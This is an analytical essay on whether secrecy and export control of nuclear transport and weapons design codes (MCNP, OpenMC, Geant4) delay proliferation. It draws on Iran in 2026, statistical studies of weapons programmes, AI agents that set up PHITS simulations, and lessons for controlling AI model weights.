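Reuters' sources and experts in May 2026 talked mostly about uranium, and nobody in the report mentioned codes. Inspectors could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thought Iran still had all of it, probably deep underground. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, pointed to the loss of the air defences that had protected Iran's nuclear sites, and Albright pointed to the deaths of the scientists.

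The latest statements are also about material and access. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November 13. IAEA inspectors did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025, or whether it held nuclear material. They had not returned to any of the bombed sites. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

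The political limit may be weakening. Sharifi reports in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that after Khamenei died and his son Mojtaba succeeded him, influential Iranians began to call openly for a bomb. Ynet, citing The New York Times, reported in July that American intelligence believed the new leader wanted nuclear weapons, though much of the evidence dated from before the war.

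The lack of any mention of codes is only moderate evidence that they don't matter. Officials who talk to reporters about a war tend to discuss what bombs can hit, and bombing can't eliminate a computer code that exists in many copies. If American weapons designers believed that Iran was stuck because it lacked a particular calculation, they would have good reason to keep that secret. The estimates of months may already implicitly account for Iran's lack of a tested code.

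According to Ynet, American officials think Mojtaba Khamenei sees little use in a crude device and would prefer a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. A shortage of codes matched to real tests would be much more likely to delay such a warhead than a crude first bomb, because light warheads depend more on test data, which Iran lacks. None of these officials or experts has estimated how long the delay would be.

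## MCNP, OpenMC and Geant4

American export rules were meant to keep MCNP, the Los Alamos transport code, out of Iran, but Iranian scientists used it. By the time they published their papers, they could also have downloaded free codes that do much of the same work. Two of the best known are OpenMC, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Geant4, from an international collaboration centred on CERN. Comparing the three shows how much controlling a code still achieves once others have written alternatives.

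### How a transport code works

All three codes use the Monte Carlo method. Forster, Rising and Sood (2021), in *The History of Monte Carlo and MCNP at Los Alamos*, trace it to 1946, when Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness. He tried to calculate the chance of winning, then wondered whether it would be easier to lay out a hundred games and count the wins.

A transport code simulates radiation one particle at a time. The user describes the objects, what they are made of and where the radiation starts. For each particle, the program uses random numbers, weighted by tables of nuclear data, to choose how far the particle travels before it hits an atom and what happens then. The program follows the particle until an atom absorbs it or it leaves the modeled region, then adds its contribution to the quantity the user wants to estimate. At the end, the program averages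 the results.

An average of random samples is never exact. If N is the number of particles,

statistical error ∝ 1/√N,

so four times as many particles halve the error, and a result ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many.

Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues, who develop the Japanese transport code PHITS, set a typical shielding problem in *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations* (2026). A small radioactive source emits neutrons at the centre of a ball of polyethylene, a plastic that slows and absorbs them. The user wants the smallest ball that brings the dose rate at its surface down to 5 microsieverts an hour. At that rate, someone working beside the ball full-time would receive about half the annual dose that international guidelines allow radiation workers. The user runs the code, adds or removes a centimetre of plastic and reruns it until the dose rate just meets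 the target.

The team asked for a statistical error within 5 per cent. If the result were a simple count of particles that got through, the program would need to count about 400, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root, and 20 is 5 per cent of 400. An error of 1 per cent would take 10,000. If, for illustration, only one particle in a thousand got through, the program would have to launch 400,000 particles for a 5 per cent error and ten million for 1 per cent. Thicker shields let fewer particles through, so they need longer runs.

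Most of the team's ten runs gave 29 centimetres, but two gave 26 because they left out the gamma rays that hydrogen in the plastic emits when it captures a neutron. Launching more particles would only have made the wrong answer more precise. The square-root rule applies just to random error, so users also need an independent check that they have set up the right problem.

### Where the three codes came from

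| | MCNP | OpenMC | Geant4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Los Alamos, from several older codes combined in 1977 | MIT, begun in 2011 | International collaboration centred on CERN |
| First public release | 1983 | December 2012 | December 1998 |
| Main purpose | General: reactors, shielding, medicine, detectors | Reactors, and now fusion | Particle physics detectors, and now also medicine and space |
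| Terms | Export-controlled, one named user, one stated use | Open source, under the MIT licence | Free to download, change and redistribute |

Of the three codes, MCNP has the closest connection to weapons. *A Monte Carlo Code for Particle Transport* (Forster et al., Los Alamos Science, 1994) reports that the laboratory first used the Monte Carlo method to predict chain reactions in fission devices, and dates the first such calculations on a computer to the spring of 1948. Over the next two decades, Los Alamos wrote separate codes for neutrons and for photons, which include gamma rays and X-rays, and combined them in 1977.

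The laboratory seems to have been relaxed about the first public release of MCNP. A 1980s conference abstract, *MCNP code*, described the code as "available in the public domain". *On the MCNP Forum and its Community* (Kulesza and Baird, 2025) reprints the August 1983 newsletter that announced the release. The same issue reported on a radiation-shielding conference in Tokyo, whose participants included Iranians and Libyans, and on a lecture tour of Chinese nuclear institutes by the director of the centre that distributed the code. This does not prove that anyone in those countries received MCNP, but the distributors evidently saw shielding calculations as an ordinary subject for international exchange.

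Kulesza and Baird count 24,598 MCNP licences since 1994, 73 per cent of them to US citizens. Citizens of more than 80 other countries received the rest, and over half of those licences went to citizens of France, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Germany. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee distributes the code for Los Alamos, which released the latest version in September 2025. According to RSICC's *MCNP6.3*, people use the code for radiation protection, medical physics, oil-well surveys and the design of fission and fusion reactors.

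At first, OpenMC could simulate only neutrons and lacked the decades of user feedback behind MCNP (Romano, Horelik and colleagues, *OpenMC*, 2014). By 2024 it had become a community project that also simulated photons and had new features for fusion research, according to *Demonstration of OpenMC as a framework for atomic transport and plasma interaction*.

Geant4 is a toolkit that physicists use to write their own simulations, usually of particle detectors. It takes more programming than MCNP but can be adapted to many uses.

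Besides PHITS, codes from other countries include Finland's Serpent and France's TRIPOLI-4, which the French atomic energy commission developed with the utility EDF and the reactor company Areva. Russia and China also have their own. Some of these codes are restricted too. For example, RSICC distributes Serpent for research only. So a country that cannot get MCNP has several alternatives, and a country with good reactor physicists can write its own code.

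### Whether export control led MIT to write its own

Romano and Forget, in *The OpenMC Monte Carlo particle transport code*, explained why they started from scratch and did not mention export control. They wanted a code that researchers could easily extend, that ran fast on the largest computers, that was freely available, and that was written in a modern language instead of FORTRAN 77.

The restrictions may still have contributed to OpenMC's creation. Extending a code requires its source code, and RSICC gives MCNP's source only to people who justify needing it. Non-Americans who ask for it may face a delay. At a university with many foreign students, it would have been hard to make a code based on MCNP "easily extensible" and "freely available". But the project's original focus was speed on large computers, which would have been a reason to write a new code even if MCNP had been freely available.

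The US government also helped pay for OpenMC. Romano held a fellowship sponsored by the Energy Department's naval reactors division, and the department's programme for simulating civilian reactors provided part of the funding. The department was therefore supporting an open alternative to MCNP, whose export it controls. It may have judged that a reactor code posed little danger, or the offices handling funding and export control may not have considered each other's work.

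Export control more clearly affects people choosing a code now. *PyNMC* (2026) describes a free program for simulating neutron multiplicity counting, which inspectors use to measure plutonium without opening its container. Its developers built it on OpenMC, and they list as an advantage that this "removes the licensing and export-control barriers" of an MCNP-based alternative. In this case, export control was an obstacle for people working on tools to detect the misuse of nuclear material.

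### How closely the codes agree

Romano and Forget tested OpenMC against MCNP5, the main version in use at the time, on problems from civilian reactors. They compared the two codes' results for the multiplication factor, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. This factor is exactly 1 in a reactor running steadily, and reactor engineers express small differences in it in pcm, or hundred-thousandths.

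The first problem was an infinite grid of uranium fuel rods in water. The team modelled three rod widths, running each once with a detailed treatment of how neutrons scatter off hydrogen in water and once without. The second problem was the full core of a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, with 241 fuel assemblies.

| Problem | MCNP5 | OpenMC | Difference (pcm) | Statistical error of the difference (pcm) |
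|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest rods, simple scattering | 1.01649 | 1.01656 | 7 | 7 |
| Widest rods, detailed scattering | 0.96812 | 0.96814 | 2 | 7 |
| Middle rods, simple scattering | 1.01330 | 1.01328 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle rods, detailed scattering | 0.92226 | 0.92219 | 7 | 8 |
| Narrowest rods, simple scattering | 1.01327 | 1.01309 | 18 | 9 |
| Narrowest rods, detailed scattering | 0.90921 | 0.90938 | 17 | 9 |
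| Full reactor core | 1.00023 | 1.00002 | 21 | 8 |

The last column combines the errors that Romano and Forget reported for each code. Four of the seven differences are no larger than chance would usually produce. The other three are about two to two and a half times the expected error, which chance alone would not often produce. However, Romano and Forget warned that their method may have underestimated the errors for the fuel rods. Even if the differences are real, the largest is about 0.02 per cent.

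Romano and Forget cite an earlier comparison of ten Monte Carlo codes on the same fuel rods, which found differences of up to 2 per cent, about a hundred times larger than the difference between their two codes. The ten codes used different nuclear data tables and physical approximations, and their users did not always set up the problem in the same way. Romano and Forget gave both codes the same data. So for this kind of problem, a user's choice of data and care in setup can matter far more than the choice between MCNP and OpenMC.

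Romano and Forget tested their own program, and only on neutrons in reactor-like problems. OpenMC's results agreed with those of MCNP, which has been checked extensively against experiment, so the tests support OpenMC's accuracy only where MCNP's is already well established. At a 2023 meeting reported in *The Monte Carlo Computational Summit* (2024), OpenMC's developers said that on ordinary processors it ran about as fast as other transport codes in a test with partly used fuel.

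### How long the lead lasted

MCNP was first released publicly 15 years before Geant4 and 29 years before OpenMC, both of which are open codes. Those gaps greatly overstate the effect of controlling access to MCNP. Most of the reactor engineers who wanted MCNP could get it, so few people had a strong reason to write a free replacement before OpenMC appeared.

A better measure is how long the replacement took once someone started. The MIT group began OpenMC in early 2011 and released it publicly in December 2012, by which time it matched MCNP5 closely on reactor problems. A good university team therefore needed about two years, compared with the four or five India took to build a substitute for its Cray. The MIT group had an easier task than a team working in isolation, because it could use published nuclear data in a format Los Alamos had developed and check its results against MCNP.

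The gap lasted longer for some uses. MCNP could follow neutrons and photons together in 1983, but OpenMC still could not in 2014. OpenMC also had few of the techniques that speed up calculations through thick shields, such as the one in the polyethylene example. A shield designer in 2014 therefore had good reason to prefer MCNP, though Geant4 was available to anyone willing to do the extra programming.

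### What the control still protects

MCNP falls under the Energy Department's rules on nuclear technology, which are stricter than the Commerce Department's rules, which are based on a short list of countries. Valentine (2023), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, explains that the Energy Department's rules treat modelling software as technology that can help other countries produce fissile material. People from approved countries can usually get MCNP for ordinary civilian work. Others need specific permission from the Energy Department, and a foreigner's citizenship counts even if they work in the United States.

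The rules have not kept the code rare. In an updated version of the presentation, Valentine (2024) counted more than 26,000 copies distributed since 2010. Kulesza and Baird gave a smaller total for a longer period, probably because they were counting different things. RSICC's customers for all its software come from over 100 countries. Licence holders promise not to pass on their copies, but with so many in use, it is not surprising that some ended up in Iran.

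The control is now useful mostly because RSICC records who has the code, where they work and what they say they want it for. Valentine reports that the FBI and other agencies have used these records in several investigations. But a foreign scientist who uses OpenMC leaves no such record, and someone with something to hide has good reason to choose it.

The Energy Department's rules also cover training foreign nationals on MCNP, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Restricting training might slow a foreign team more than withholding the program does, because setting up a calculation correctly is hard without experience. But universities around the world teach Monte Carlo methods, so the restriction would most affect teams with no link to any of them.

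Releasing MCNP would add little risk beyond that of the open codes. The added risk would come mainly from its extra features, its long record of testing and the loss of the customer records. Valentine is right that modelling software has both peaceful and military uses, but this is equally true of software that anyone can already download.

### What the control costs its users

The burden on each user is modest. RSICC charged a general fee of $950 in 2023 but waived it for nuclear engineering departments at American universities. Students complained about the wait for a copy, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises them to have their instructor write a detailed statement of what the code will be used for. A properly prepared student request typically takes two weeks, or longer around the start of the academic year, when most student requests arrive.

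MCNP's licence terms also make it harder for people to work together. Each licence covers one person, one employer and one purpose, and people who change jobs must dispose of their copy and register again. A university that installs MCNP on a shared computer must get a licence for every system administrator, because some may hold a citizenship that bars them from the code. Researchers with colleagues in countries outside the approved list may find it simpler for everyone to use OpenMC.

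These burdens have not driven most users away. RSICC sent out over 1,200 copies of MCNP in the first three months of the 2024 budget year, about as many as the new licences Forster and colleagues reported for a typical full year. Many users presumably stay because their employers and regulators already trust the code's results. But the burdens fall almost entirely on people with legitimate uses, since anyone the rules turn away can use a free code.

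### Why this says little about weapons codes

OpenMC's development does not show that a university could also replace a weapons design code in two years. A transport code does only part of what a weapons design code does, and nobody has fitted it to weapons tests. The lack of test results matters most. OpenMC's developers could check their program against public answers to reactor problems and against MCNP. Someone who wrote an open weapons code would have no published record of test explosions to compare it with, and no one who held a classified code could lawfully run the comparison.

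The history of MCNP therefore shows that controls on a program quickly lose value when the knowledge behind it is public and other people can check their own versions. The knowledge behind weapons codes is only partly public, and other people can hardly check their own versions at all. The openness of transport codes fits equally well whether secrecy about weapons codes is useless or still works.

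### AI agents that set up the calculations

Even free transport codes are hard to use, and since 2025 several groups have built AI systems to help. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes AutoFLUKA, which connects a language model to FLUKA, another transport code. Idaho National Laboratory's MOOSEnger does similar work for reactor simulations. It looks up documentation, drafts the input file, runs the simulation, diagnoses errors and stores what it has learned for later sessions, according to *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026).

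*PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 282 tasks with PHITS, running the resulting input files to check whether they produced the correct physical results. Without added information, the model succeeded on 95 per cent of requests to edit a working file and 70 per cent of requests to repair a broken one, but it never succeeded in writing a complete file from a description. Given the user manual and a catalogue of PHITS's rules, it succeeded 57 per cent of the time in a single attempt, and systems that could run the code and correct their mistakes reached 66 to 73 per cent.

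Ji and Boriskina think the model did badly at first partly because little about PHITS is on the public web, so the model saw few examples in training. They built most of the catalogue by having a language model go through PHITS's source code, and an expert then corrected it. Restricting source code therefore has a new effect, because people without the source would find such a catalogue harder to prepare. But the effect may not last, because a newer model might learn enough from the manual and from trial and error.

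Sato and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on five PHITS tasks, one of which was the polyethylene shield. They ran each task ten times. Two of the tasks required the agent to rebuild PHITS with added functions. The agents succeeded every time, although previously only advanced users could have done the harder of the two. But the agents had a lot of help from the team, which had rewritten its manuals, lectures and examples for AI systems and refined its instructions after earlier attempts went wrong.

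Several runs gave questionable answers, even though every run finished normally, without geometry errors, and met the target for statistical error where the team had set one. The team found the problems only by comparing the ten runs and rereading the files. In one task, two runs gave about a third of the usual answer because of a conflict between settings. The PHITS manual warns about this conflict, but neither agent had found the warning. A beginner with a single run would probably have accepted the wrong number.

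In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) respond to this problem by not letting a language model make the final decision. In their system, learned models propose actions, fixed rules block any that break physical limits, and established physics programs confirm the result. They work for the company that built the system and plan to extend it to small reactors, though they say parts of the reactor work remain a research goal. Their design addresses only part of what went wrong in the PHITS runs, because the two runs that left out the gamma rays used an established physics program, which correctly solved the problem the agents had set up.

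## Statistical studies of how long weapons programmes take

The history of one country can show which task its scientists were struggling with, but not how long they would have taken under other conditions, so researchers have also compared many countries. They have found that programmes have taken longer since 1970, although far more information is public and computers are far cheaper. They disagree about how much foreign help speeds a programme up and how much export controls slow it down. Nobody has estimated the effect of having a weapons design code, and there have been too few programmes for anyone to do it reliably.

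### The slowdown after 1970

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted 17 "dedicated" nuclear weapons projects, in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. He measured the time from the start of each project to its first nuclear test or, for Israel and Pakistan, to when they reportedly had usable but untested weapons. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later have succeeded, taking about 17 years on average.

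Many specialists had expected weapons programmes to be quick. In a roundtable on Hymans's work published by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, a contributor cited Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman's view that a determined industrial society could acquire nuclear weapons "less than three years from go".

The fall in the success rate is probably not due to chance. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 projects, the probability that all seven early projects succeeded would be about 0.6 per cent. That figure would mean less if Hymans had chosen 1970 because it divided the record most sharply, but the year is a natural choice because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force then. He also counts Iran among the ten later projects, although its outcome is still open.

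The averages are less reliable. The 17-year figure comes from three countries, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. MacKenzie's dates give South Africa eight years, and if Hymans used similar ones, the other two must have averaged more than 20. The averages also depend on which event counts as the end of a programme. *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch, 2014) dates Pakistan's decision to build a bomb to 1972, its first highly enriched uranium to 1983, its first weapon that a plane could deliver to 1986 and its tests to 1998. Pakistan therefore took 11, 14 or 26 years, depending on the event chosen.

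The slowdown in later weapons programmes counts against the idea that information was the main obstacle. Hymans notes that most of the scientific secrets of the first weapons projects came out long ago, and later projects still did worse. But weapons design codes stayed secret throughout, so the trend cannot show how later programmes would have done with them.

### Management, money and the decision to hurry

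Hymans thinks later programmes were slower because politicians managed them badly. In the early nuclear states, including the Soviet Union, scientists and engineers had enough control over their work to base decisions on evidence. Most later programmes were in developing countries where, in his account, a dominant leader could overrule the experts and reward flattery. India was an exception. It had inherited strong institutions from British rule, and it exploded a device ten years after starting. China succeeded because the general in charge of its project, Nie Rongzhen, protected his scientists from Mao's politics. They finished three years ahead of schedule, and Hymans doubts that China would have had a bomb by the mid-1970s if they had still been working on it when the Cultural Revolution began.

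He rejects poverty as the explanation, since the countries that failed had a higher average income per head than those that succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an oil exporter such as Libya can have a high income and few engineers. The evidence for the management theory is skewed, because historians know most about bad management in programmes that failed, where people went looking for the causes. A researcher who already knows the outcome may also judge the same interference by a leader more harshly in Iraq than in the Soviet Union.

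Koch's dissertation tests a related idea with a formal statistical model. She studied every country in the world from 1939 to see which decided to start a weapons programme, and then every weapons programme to see when governments decided to speed it up. She used Cox models, which estimate the chance that an event will happen in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(bx).

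Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance at time t, x is a feature of the country and b is the estimated effect of that feature. If b were 0.7, a country with the feature would be about twice as likely to make the decision at any given time as one without it.

Koch found that a rival with nuclear weapons or ambitions and previous experience with reactors had the greatest effect on decisions to start a programme. Governments were more likely to speed up a programme when its nuclear agency was more independent, and less likely when civilian control of the military was weak. The finding about agencies fits Hymans's argument about scientists' autonomy. However, a decision to speed up does not necessarily produce an earlier weapon. By Koch's dates, Pakistan decided to speed up in 1975 and again in 1977, but did not have highly enriched uranium until 1983.

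### Whether foreign help speeds a programme up

Access to a foreign code would be a form of foreign help, so studies of help in general are relevant. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) compiled data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

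Fuhrmann's article drew a published exchange, *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). The political scientist Nicholas Miller later argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the link between civilian nuclear power and weapons is overstated. The effect of civilian nuclear aid is hard to isolate because suppliers choose whom to help. In other work, Fuhrmann found that they favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Such countries often face threats of their own, and might have wanted a bomb even without a reactor from abroad.

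*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) used new data on sensitive nuclear assistance and found that it was important in determining which states acquired weapons. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* gives Kroenig's definition of such assistance as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade fissile material, or plants for making such material. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring access to codes, since a government that handed over a code would presumably be giving away design information. But the category also includes uranium and enrichment plants, so the data cannot show how much a design alone helps. It also leaves out theft, which is how officials feared the Los Alamos codes would spread.

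Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, doubts that even sensitive help has achieved much. He notes that such transfers happened at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. After obtaining a technology, he argues, recipients must still put it into production and fit it into an existing programme, and the states most eager for help are often the least able to do either.

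Montgomery's main example is Khan's stolen centrifuge plans. The plans were incomplete, came without the designers' tacit knowledge, and described a complicated machine that its owners had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler machine to pursue the stolen one, which took six years. Home-grown programmes that built simple machines took two years on average. When Khan sold the same technology abroad, the common parts also made it easier for intelligence agencies to track the buyers. Montgomery adds that North Korea used plutonium in its first test, so Khan's enrichment technology did not bring that test forward.

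The comparison of six years with two is limited because it covers only the time needed to develop a centrifuge, whereas a weapons programme must also build enough centrifuges to produce a bomb's worth of uranium. Simple centrifuges each produce less, so Pakistan would have needed more of them. Still, Montgomery has identified a possible delay that estimates of a stolen code's value usually ignore. Designers could lose time if they set aside their own work to learn a foreign code and then could not make it work or did not trust it.

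### Centrifuge knowledge

Centrifuges offer researchers more cases than bombs do, because many countries developed them for civilian purposes. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, used the history of 20 countries and once-secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export rules could control. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he examined 21 programmes and found that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal resources. MIT News reported his conclusion that existing controls would not have stopped past programmes.

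American officials had foreseen the problem. In 1960, studies for the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, estimated that countries with little industry would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country. The commission's staff recommended classifying centrifuge technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, but recognised that secrecy could limit the spread of only the latest work. That July, the engineer Gernot Zippe described a simple Soviet-type machine in an unclassified report for the University of Virginia. The head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he had obtained a copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

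A 2017 history of centrifuge technology covered nine countries that were not known to be seeking weapons but became capable of making them. Australia's programme began with two staff and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. The author concluded that technology controls and secrecy could not reliably limit centrifuge knowledge. He also used a regression to estimate whether experience with an older type of centrifuge had helped countries develop the Soviet type. On average, that experience saved 0.3 months, give or take 11.8 months, so it may have shortened development by about a year, lengthened it by about a year or made no difference.

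Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, four of the countries that have caused most concern, fit Kemp's account poorly. According to the presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, they could not make centrifuges on their own and turned to illicit or questionable foreign suppliers. But buying parts does not prove that they had no alternative. Montgomery thinks such governments wanted a quick route and lacked confidence in their own industry. A country able to build a simple machine could therefore still depend on imports because its leaders had chosen one that was harder to build.

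The spread of centrifuge knowledge is only partly a guide to what would happen with weapons codes. Engineers can test a centrifuge by spinning it, so a general description may be enough to start from, but weapons designers would need a nuclear test to try out a complete design. Kemp's finding also counts against the view that code secrecy is unimportant. If fissile material has become easier to produce, weapons design is more likely to determine how long a programme takes, and secrecy matters most when it does.

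### Whether export controls cause delay

Lundy (1998), who led the export control project at Los Alamos, argued in *Nuclear Export Controls and the CTBT* that export controls make weapons programmes more expensive and longer. He thought a programme might well take ten years or more, and that the speed at which Pakistan could buy parts had apparently limited its progress. He also observed that some of the programmes that imported least had been very slow.

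Lundy had worked on export controls for 15 years and had reason to believe in them. His observation about imports has another explanation. A poor or isolated country imports little and also has fewer engineers, so it would probably be slow even if nobody restricted its purchases. Hymans adds that export controls were weak until the early 1990s, by which time programmes had already slowed down. But if Lundy was right about Pakistan, even weak controls had some effect.

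Koch later examined the secondary effects of supply controls in *Frustration and Delay* (2019). Such effects include the work a country must do when it cannot buy what it wants, as when India built its own supercomputers. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian research group, concluded that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage, and advised governments to limit controls to a few critical technologies.

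Lundy also explained why secrecy and export controls cover different things. About half the items on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods were there because a state could use them to turn fissile material into weapons. The most specialised weapons items were not on any shared list, because the nuclear states had always kept them classified and even describing them would help proliferators. The same is true of weapons design codes, so studies of how well export controls work provide little evidence about the effect of keeping codes secret.

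### How large an effect would have to be

No known cross-country data set records access to weapons design codes, so no one has estimated how such access affects the time a state takes to build its first weapon. Adding this information would not make an estimate possible, because no state is known to have had a foreign design code when it built its first weapon, and the entry would be "no" for every country.

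Even if some states had obtained codes, an effect would be hard to see. Suppose that five programmes had codes and five did not, and that times to first weapon within each group typically vary by about five years, measured as a standard deviation. The standard error is the amount by which the difference between the two averages would typically miss the true difference by chance:

standard error = 5 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 3.2 years.

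By the usual convention, researchers treat a gap as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. With ten programmes, that takes a gap of about 2.3 standard errors, or just over seven years. Larger groups would help:

| Programmes in each group | Standard error (years) | Smallest gap that would stand out (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
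| 20 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Hymans's list has 17 projects in all. He found a gap of about ten years between the early and later successes, which is large enough to detect on the same assumption about the spread of programme lengths. A code would probably save much less time. The Nth Country designers took under three years in all, and a finished design would have saved Iraq's crash plan about half a year at most. Researchers would need about 100 programmes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a saving of two years.

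The assumed spread of five years may be too large for similar countries. The six programmes in MacKenzie's list have a spread of only about 2.3 years, and with that spread a gap of about 3.4 years between two groups of five would be detectable. But the groups in a real comparison would probably be far more unequal in size. If new documents showed that just one of Hymans's 17 projects had used a stolen code, that project would have to differ from the others by about 11 years for the difference to be detectable, assuming a spread of five years.

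Studies with small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. If codes really saved two years, a study of ten programmes would usually find no significant saving, and in the rare cases when it did, its estimate would be more than three times too high. A study that found no significant effect would also be poor evidence that codes don't matter.

### What else affects the dates

Even a larger sample would not allow a fair comparison between states that obtained a code and states that did not. A state that obtained one would have better spies or more generous allies than most, and would probably also want the bomb more.

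Political will also affects how long a weapons programme appears to take. According to Volpe's *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), most states that could make fissile material over the previous five decades delayed building weapons or chose not to build them. If a researcher measures from the date such a state gained this ability, years of hesitation count as years of technical difficulty. Measuring from the decision to build a bomb is better, but some governments never make a clear decision. The political scientist Scott Sagan has criticised studies of how quickly states could build weapons for too often neglecting politics.

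Sanctions affect which countries are in the sample. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that American sanctions since the late 1970s had deterred states from starting weapons programmes but had not stopped those already under way. The states that went ahead anyway were presumably more determined or less dependent on the United States. Some were isolated, which could have slowed their programmes. Lundy thought that export controls had also discouraged some countries from starting. If code secrecy ever had that effect, a study of programmes that did start would miss it, though none of the programmes described so far ended because it lacked a code.

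Abandoned programmes create another bias. If a government gives up after 12 years, researchers know only that it would have needed more than 12. Hymans's averages leave such projects out, so they understate how long a typical project would have taken. Cox models like Koch's can use unfinished cases, but they assume that programmes that stopped were otherwise progressing like those that continued. In practice, slow programmes are probably more likely to be cancelled. Hymans believes Saddam Hussein had largely lost faith in his nuclear scientists by the time he invaded Kuwait.

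Researchers usually adjust for such differences by adding variables to the model, but each variable uses up some of the information in a small sample. The 2017 centrifuge history could not adjust directly for each country's industrial strength or the priority it gave the project, because staff and budget figures were missing for most programmes. Substitutes for those figures would probably have required more variables than there were programmes to study.

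## What the nuclear record implies for AI model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers set by training, and whoever has them can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

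A single leaked copy of a model's weights ends its owner's control over them, as with a weapons code. American officials have twice tried to control advanced models with export licences. Nobody has a figure for how much code secrecy delayed proliferation, so the nuclear cases cannot provide an estimate for AI, but they help in working out when withholding a program delays anyone.

### Marginal risk as a delay

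Researchers usually judge an open-weight release by its marginal risk, the extra risk compared with the alternatives people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing it. An analyst names a particular threat, then assesses how serious it already is with existing tools such as search engines and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then asks what risk the open model adds, how easily defences could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to published studies of misuse and found that the research was not yet good enough to show how large the marginal risk was.

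Later that year NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, made much the same comparison in a report to the president. It recommended that the government watch for evidence of new risks and leave open weights unrestricted for now. The agency warned that other countries could use American models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, but also that American restrictions might prompt some states to restrict open-source systems themselves.

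The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights may be high in January but zero in August if another developer has published an equally good model by then. A control on weights therefore reduces risk only until a comparable model is freely available.

How much that time is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a company has a model that can find weaknesses in computer systems, and a comparable open-weight model will appear L months later. Defenders who can use the company's model need P months to fix the weaknesses. If the company published its weights at once, criminals would have P months to exploit them. If it kept the weights private, criminals would have only whatever part of the P months remained after the open model appeared, so the company would have prevented

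min(P, L) months of exposure.

If P is six months, secrecy prevents four months of exposure when L is four months and all six when L is seven. This calculation is simplified, because defenders never fix everything and attackers do not all start on the same day. But it shows why a few months' difference in the lag can matter a lot, and why a delay helps little if defenders don't use it.

Some companies want a stricter test before governments act. An industry letter in favour of open weights, which Microsoft (2026) published in August, asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms. That test is reasonable for harms that build up slowly, but it works badly for a release that nobody can take back. It could also miss real harm. Nobody demonstrated any harm from the missing Los Alamos tapes of weapons codes, but their loss may still have caused some.

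### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both measured how long ago the best closed models reached the level of current open-weight models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking and security tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

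Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, the latest from October.

| Date of estimate | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

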